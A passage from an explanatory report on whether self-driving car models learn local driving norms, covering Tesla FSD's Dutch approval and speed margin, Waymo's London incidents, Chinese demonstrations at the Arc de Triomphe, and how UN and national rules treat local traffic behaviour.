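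RDW doesn't define a relevant incident. Even if there were no incidents of any kind, 24 million kilometres of driving would be statistically compatible with a true rate of up to one incident every 8 million kilometres. The drivers may also have prevented some incidents by taking over.

In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (April 2026), the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, asked RDW whether it had tested the system in other EU countries and how it had checked that the system was equally safe on their roads. In its later explanation, RDW treats Europe as a single area and gives no results by country.

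NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026) reports that Tesla also gave RDW its own published safety statistics, which independent researchers called misleading marketing. RDW says it did not rely on the manufacturer's information alone, and that Tesla's American and European software versions are not comparable. Teslas that drive differently in Amsterdam and Austin may therefore be running different software rather than switching between learned norms.

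Speeding became the main dispute. Drivers could let the system exceed the limit by up to 50 per cent. RDW, quoted in Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026), justified this on grounds of safety and traffic flow. Driving over the limit to keep up with traffic may be normal locally, but it is still illegal. The Star's *Exclusive-Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026) reported that a Swedish official was "quite surprised" that Tesla allowed speeding. Sweden's transport administration recommended voting against EU-wide approval unless Tesla removed the function, Claims Journal (2026) reported.

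In November, RDW approved cutting the maximum margin over the speed limit from 50 to 10 per cent, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). On a French motorway with a limit of 130 km/h, that lowers the theoretical top speed from 195 to 143 km/h. Because the driver sets this margin, the fact that a Tesla exceeds the limit along with local traffic is not evidence that its model has learned a local habit.

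Other objections concerned physical conditions. A Finnish official questioned hands-free driving on icy roads at 80 km/h, and Nordic regulators asked how the system would handle moose. Finland has since recognised the Dutch approval, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*.

There is less evidence for China. Free Malaysia Today's *Self-driving car AI firm Wayve expands to Asia* (2025) reports that Tesla began offering similar functions on Chinese city streets in February 2025, but it does not describe how the cars behaved among Chinese drivers.

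### Waymo's incidents in London

Waymo, an American company, began a pilot in London in April 2026 with safety drivers on board. That month, one of its cars drove through police tape at a crime scene in west London. Elliott, in *'Driverless’ taxi crashes into London crime scene as detectives probe double stabbing*, describes an autonomous car that seemed not to detect the police lights, but also quotes Waymo's reply that a person had been driving it manually. If Waymo is right, the incident is not evidence of how the model drives.

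LBC's *Waymo self-driving car wakes London street at 4am* (2026) reports that Waymo cars turned into the same dead-end street three times in a week in May, and that one mounted the kerb as it reversed out. The repetition suggests a problem with maps or route planning rather than with local driving norms.

*London is the big test for driverless cars* (Wolmar, 2026) gives an example closer to a norm. Wolmar, a transport writer and long-standing sceptic of driverless cars, overtook one that had stopped in a one-way street, apparently because it could not determine whether a car being parked was in its way. A local driver might have known whether to wait or squeeze past. But Wolmar could not tell from outside what had made the car stop, or whether the safety driver was in control.

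Waymo's cars also make mistakes in the United States. LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban* reports that they have driven into police scenes in Atlanta and Los Angeles, and that California banned them from its motorways in November 2026 after incidents that included three cars entering a construction zone. A type of error in London points to a transfer problem only if it happens more often there than on comparable American streets.

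Waymo says drivers from the taxi company Nihon Kotsu have been collecting data in its cars in Tokyo since April 2025. Because they are professional drivers, the traffic around them may be a better guide to ordinary driving habits than their own driving. Waymo's *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027* describes its plan for the first driverless public trips there, subject to permits.

### Chinese systems at the Arc de Triomphe

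During the Paris Motor Show in October 2026, Chinese companies demonstrated their systems on the roundabout at the Arc de Triomphe, where twelve avenues meet on a ring without lanes. According to Motorionline's *JAECOO 7 e Momenta*, cars already on the ring must give way to those entering, the opposite of the rule at most Italian roundabouts.

A prototype from the carmaker Jaecoo, running software by Momenta, drove 11.38 kilometres through Paris, including the ring, without the safety driver taking over. Motorionline says that Momenta's model learns physical laws and common sense from driving data, but one successful trip can't test that. Suppose a system needs help at random moments, on average once every 20 kilometres. The chance that it completes a trip of this length without help is

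$$e^{-11.38/20} \approx 0.57$$

It would therefore succeed on more than half of such trips.

A reporter's account of a ride in a Denza, a premium car made by BYD, is more informative because it describes the car's mistakes. In Le Journal de l'Automobile's *BYD s'active sur la conduite autonome en Europe pour 2027* (2026), the car drove round the Arc de Triomphe without the driver touching the wheel or pedals. Later it stopped at a green light for pedestrians waiting on the pavement, then tried to set off on red. It also cut across people who had the right of way on a crossing. A day after this account appeared, a BYD product manager told reporters that the system could do everything a human can, according to LaPresse's *Salone dell'auto di Parigi, su strada con la Denza Z9 GT* (2026).

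A more courteous norm than the Parisian one might explain why the car stopped for people at the kerb, but not why it cut across others on a crossing. Mistakes in both directions fit a system that has trouble working out who has priority, although a single ride is weak evidence. Le Journal de l'Automobile suggests another possible cause, which is that BYD's cars can exchange data with street equipment in China but have to rely on their own sensors in Europe. BYD had already driven more than 10,000 kilometres in Paris to adapt the system, so this was not zero-shot transfer.

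When a car does follow a local rule, the knowledge may not come from its learned model. IO+'s *TomTom partners with DeepRoute.ai on self-driving cars* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepRoute.ai combined its software with map data from the Dutch firm TomTom for its Paris demonstration, partly to deal with rules that vary by region. Engineers would have to repeat the drive without the map data to find out what the model had learned by itself.

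### Few takeovers can hide a wrong norm

A cautious car can complete a trip almost anywhere without having learned local norms. Driving Vision News (2026) describes a Wayve car meeting a delivery van in a narrow old-town street. The car slowed early, kept to the right and made its turn without forcing the van to brake hard. This approach would have worked whether van drivers in that town usually wait or go first.

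The same is true when pedestrians are waiting to cross. Suppose a car stops for every waiting pedestrian in both regions of the earlier example. The safety driver has little reason to take over in either region. But only 30 per cent of drivers in region B stop, so the car stops 70 percentage points more often than local drivers do, and the driver behind may not expect it to.

Takeovers become more useful when companies sort them by cause. The table shows invented figures for one system, in takeovers per 1,000 kilometres.

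| Cause of takeover | Home country | New country |
|---|---|---|
| Misread a road, sign or light | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Broke a traffic rule | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Misjudged who would give way | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Safety driver's precaution | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Total | 3.0 | 6.0 |

Takeovers double in the new country, but only 0.2 of the increase of 3.0 comes from misjudgements about who would give way. Someone who saw only the total could have suspected a serious problem with local norms. A fair comparison would also need the same safety drivers in both countries, or drivers with the same instructions, because a nervous driver takes over sooner.

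Companies could also publish how often their cars give way, alongside the rate for local drivers at the same crossings and speeds. If the local rate differs between two countries and the car's doesn't, the car is not adapting. This doesn't show what the model has learned, since engineers may have made the car stop for everyone as a precaution. The model's predictions about other drivers would be a more direct measure. If it predicts the first country's rate of stopping when the car is in the second, it has the wrong norm, however safely the car drives.

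Wayve may already have enough recordings to estimate how often drivers in each city yield to pedestrians. Its cars drove for more than 10,000 hours in the first 90 cities of its tour, half of that in dense urban areas. If they recorded just one encounter between another driver and a waiting pedestrian per urban hour, Wayve would have about 5,000 encounters, or an average of 55 per city. In a city where 30 per cent of drivers stop, the estimate would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

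## What the answer means for international deployment

A company that sells self-driving cars in a new country can't change how people there drive and walk, so it has to adapt the car. The changes needed depend on what the model has already learned.

### If the model holds only physics

A model of this kind treats the options in every free choice as equally likely. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h approaches a green light while people wait to cross. About 76 per cent of pedestrians who arrive on a red pedestrian light in Strasbourg cross before it changes, compared with 6 per cent in Nagoya. The model predicts a 50 per cent chance of crossing in both cities.

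The company could make the car prepare for anything physically possible. With a reaction time of one second and brakes that slow it at 4 m/s², a car can stop within 10 metres only at 21 km/h or less. Slowing to that speed near waiting pedestrians might be reasonable in Strasbourg. In Nagoya, the car would drive slowly through green lights in case someone stepped out, which few people there do. To drive normally in both cities, it needs information about local behaviour.

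### If it holds one region's norms

A model trained only in Nagoya would apply that city's habits elsewhere. In Strasbourg, it would predict that only 6 per cent of the people who arrive on red will cross early, instead of 76 per cent. The car would still brake once its sensors detected someone stepping out, but it would have missed the chance to slow down beforehand. At 50 km/h, it would travel 14 metres during each second of delay.

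In Strasbourg, this model is worse than one that encodes only physical regularities, because it makes wrong predictions with high confidence. Its log loss, the measure used in training, would be 2.20 there, compared with 0.69 for a model that always predicts 50 per cent (lower is better).

A model can misinterpret signals in the same way. Suppose a car's driving model was trained in Hungary, where two quick headlight flashes mean thank you. The car moves into the left lane of a German motorway, and a driver coming up fast behind it flashes twice as a warning. If the model interprets the flashes as thanks, they won't prompt the car to speed up or move back.

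### If it holds several norms

A model that has learned several norms can still apply the wrong one. A car can use satellite navigation to determine which country it is in, but not where the other drivers come from. Traffic law changes at the border between Strasbourg, in France, and Kehl, in Germany, for example, but drivers who cross the bridge over the Rhine may keep their habits. A car should therefore follow the traffic law of the country it is in, but predict people's behavior partly from what they have been doing.

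Suppose regions A and B from the earlier example share a border, and a fifth of the drivers in a town in B come from A. If the visitors still stop for pedestrians 80 per cent of the time and the locals 30 per cent, the overall rate is 40 per cent. A model that applies B's norm to everyone predicts a rate that is 10 percentage points too low on average, but 50 points too low for each visitor.

Number plates would help identify visitors, but not reliably. A tourist may be driving a hired car with local plates, and someone who commutes across the border may have picked up B's habits years ago. Even a new visitor may adapt after seeing how the locals drive. The model could also rely on plates too much. If several foreign coaches park outside a stadium, it might apply their country's norms to the whole street, much as a single local word changed the language models' answers.

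### Predicting a habit without copying it

A car in Strasbourg should predict that people will cross on red, but engineers must still decide how it should treat unlawful or dangerous habits. If they keep the world model separate from the policy, they can train the world model on local recordings and choose a different standard for the car's own conduct.

This is harder in an end-to-end system, where one model handles everything from the camera images to the driving decision. Recordings that help the model predict local drivers may also teach it to drive like them, and regulators may struggle to detect this. In October 2026 Japan asked a UN working group to consider whether such systems need their own requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises working papers on vehicle regulation. Japan's concerns included the difficulty of seeing how these systems make decisions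 and of finding the cause of an accident.

The main argument for copying local habits is that other people can then predict the car. In region B, an automated car that stops for a pedestrian may surprise the driver behind. Suppose both cars are doing 50 km/h, one second apart, and brake equally hard. A following driver who reacts in 0.67 seconds stops with about 5 metres to spare, but one who takes 1.5 seconds hits the car in front.

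Lu and colleagues want automated cars to assimilate into the local driving culture, which they say sometimes goes against traffic regulations. Their recalibration fits the car to whatever local drivers did, so on its own it would copy speeding as well as courtesy. They also write that the mismatch between automated cars and human drivers is eroding public trust. Their tests don't measure trust, because they use recordings of ordinary traffic, which can't show how people would react to an automated car that ignored local habits.

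In region B, most drivers can carry on safely only because pedestrians wait for them. A car that copied those drivers would leave pedestrians waiting just as long, even if the law required it to stop. It would also help sustain the habit, especially if the company trained the next version on recordings of its own cars. If instead a fifth of the cars in B were automated and always stopped, the share of cars stopping would rise from 30 to 44 per cent. Human drivers might then come to expect others to stop, which is one of Bicchieri's conditions for a norm.

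The case for following the law is simplest when a habit is both illegal and dangerous. Speeding is more disputed, as the argument over Tesla's speed margin showed, because a car that keeps to the limit when everyone else exceeds it can disrupt traffic.

A common safety standard can also conflict with local driving habits. The UN rule for automated lane keeping, reproduced by the legal research site Lexploria, sets a minimum gap of 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h, or 26.7 metres, whatever local drivers do. If a car 4.5 metres long pulls into the middle of that gap, the automated car is left with about 11 metres in front of it. It must drop back almost 16 metres to restore the minimum, which takes about 16 seconds if it drives 1 m/s slower than the car in front. Where drivers are used to following closely, another car may fill the gap before it finishes.

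Following local norms often doesn't conflict with law or safety. A car joining a motorway might speed up first, as British drivers expect, or slow down, as German drivers prefer. If both are legal and safe, there is good reason for the car to do what local drivers expect.

Where a local habit is illegal or puts others at risk, the car can predict it without copying it. In region B, it could brake earlier and more gently because the driver behind may not expect it to stop. This requires an accurate model of local norms even though the car doesn't follow them.

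Another option is to tell other road users that a car is driving itself. Japan has proposed marker lamps on the front and rear of automated vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs reports that about 70 per cent of people surveyed in Japan, Britain, the United States and Germany supported making automated driving visible from outside. Their support doesn't establish that they would drive more safely around such a car. The lamps also wouldn't indicate whether the car was about to stop.

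### What the UN rules require

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for the first global rules on fully automated driving. It passed identical rules under two international agreements (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). Under the 1958 agreement, which has 62 parties, a car produced in one member country can be sold in the others without further controls. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition.

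UN Regulation 185, the version under the 1958 agreement, is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object, which means at least 13 of the 62.

Manufacturers will have to show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They will do this with a safety case, a documented set of claims, arguments and evidence (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The car must also obey traffic laws, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring its safety after launch.

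The rules set no numerical performance thresholds. Manufacturers must describe the conditions in which the system is meant to operate, including its geographic limits, other road users and the traffic context, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). None of these accounts mentions a fixed amount of testing in each country of use. The manufacturer has to argue that the car is safe wherever it is meant to drive, and the approval authority judges whether the evidence is good enough.

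That authority may be in another country. In January, Switzerland asked whether the regulation's expertise requirements for approval authorities also covered those that receive an approval from abroad. Britain's representative answered that they covered only the authority granting it, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A German authority could therefore judge whether a car is ready for pedestrians in Nagoya.

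### A competent and careful driver

The standard of a competent and careful driver allows for local norms but doesn't specify which ones count. Under guidance proposed in July 2026 for automated driving systems (ADS), manufacturers should explain how they apply the standard and should also account for "national specificities", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Manufacturers may compare the car with a model of a human driver or specify the right behaviour directly.

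The choice matters in region B, where a reference driver based on average local behaviour would fail to stop for most pedestrians, so failing to stop would count as competent driving. The proposed guidance partly deals with this by asking manufacturers to select, process and interpret data on human drivers appropriately. For instance, a manufacturer could use only data from drivers with good safety records, or it could require the car to stop for pedestrians and use local data only to predict other people's behaviour.

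In April 2026, WMG, a research department at the University of Warwick, made a smaller proposal that also concerns norms. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), it would add "traffic behaviour" to a passage about traffic laws in the guidance on safety cases, because the definition of a system's operating conditions doesn't cover such behaviour. Without this change, a manufacturer might describe a country's roads, weather and laws in detail without mentioning how often its drivers give way.

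The guidance would have limited force. Another proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would clarify that the guidance adds no requirements and that its examples are not compulsory. The forum is due to consider adopting the guidance in March 2027, after the regulation is expected to take effect.

An authority that wanted evidence about norms could compare, for each country on the manufacturer's list, the rate at which the model predicts that drivers will give way with the rate observed at comparable crossings. It could also ask how often the car itself gives way, since a car may predict drivers correctly and still behave in a way that surprises them.

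### National approval

The UN rules don't replace national ones. Under the EU regulation (EUR-Lex), member states keep the right to regulate how fully automated vehicles circulate in traffic. The European Commission's (2021) draft of the regulation's application form had a line for the member states and specific areas where the system had been assessed for compliance with local traffic rules. This is closer to evidence from each country of use, but it concerns codified rules, not norms.

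Britain will add its own authorisation and licensing under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*), so approval under the UN rules alone would not be enough to put a driverless taxi on London's streets.

China and the United States will differ more, although both voted for the same text. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China published a mandatory national standard on 30 July 2026, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* (2025) describes a method Chinese researchers developed to test whether a car obeys the traffic rules of the country where it is driving. The method covers 12 core driving tasks with 398 evaluation criteria. Passing such tests would show that a foreign car follows Chinese law, but not necessarily that it can predict drivers who break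 it.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal safety rule is specific to automated driving. NHTSA, the country's road-safety regulator, says in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that each party to the 1998 agreement follows its own process for incorporating all or part of the global text. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States won't write the text into its regulations. However, NHTSA is considering a chapter in its voluntary guidance on obeying the laws of multiple jurisdictions, a problem American companies already face when they expand from one state to another.

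UN rules for driver assistance are more lenient because a person remains responsible. As published on EUR-Lex, they accept that a system may be unable to follow every traffic rule, partly because those rules vary between countries. They rely on the driver to make up for this, but a fully automated car has no driver.

### Countries with few recordings

Most recordings come from places where companies already see a market. China and the United States had about 8,000 robotaxis between them in 2025, in more than two dozen major cities, according to International Energy Agency figures reported in The Straits Times. The agency forecasts between 700,000 and three million worldwide by 2035, but in only 40 to 80 major cities. Cities outside that group will contribute few robotaxi recordings. Public datasets don't make up for this, since even CROWD has little footage from Africa.

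Lu and colleagues warn that reliance on local data will make the deployment of automated cars less fair over time, because places without recordings will get cars that fit them badly. They propose recalibration, which they tested on China and the United States, using 1 or 2 per cent of their recordings for the adjustment, so they could check the results against the rest. A company could make the same adjustment in a country with very little data, but would have little left to test it on.

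A basic check requires a manageable amount of data. If each estimate took 84 encounters, as in the earlier example for region B, a company studying ten habits on three kinds of road would need 2,520 encounters. At one useful encounter per hour, ten cars driving eight hours a day could collect them in about a month. Rare signals and unusual junctions would take longer.

A city could film its own crossings, as researchers did in Dhaka, instead of relying on car companies for data. Fixed cameras cover only a few places, but they record people's usual behaviour without a test car in the traffic. A local authority could use the results to check several companies' models.

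Written rules can make up for part of the missing data. The driving models discussed earlier did much better when they received the relevant local rule, and a country's traffic code exists even if nobody has filmed its streets. The code specifies what a car should do at a crossing, but not how many other drivers will do the same. A car in a new country could therefore follow the written law from the first day and still predict other people's behavior poorly. Until its predictions improved, it would have to leave more room and drive more slowly, like the physics-only car in Nagoya.

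Once cars are in service, the UN rules require manufacturers to monitor them, which will produce local data. But the measures of danger used with that data may come from other countries. The European Commission tested possible warning signs on SHRP2, a set of American recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving better than time to collision did, scoring 0.883 against 0.832 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A regulator that set a threshold from these recordings could get many false alarms in places where drivers follow more closely, because other cars would keep pulling in just ahead of the automated one.
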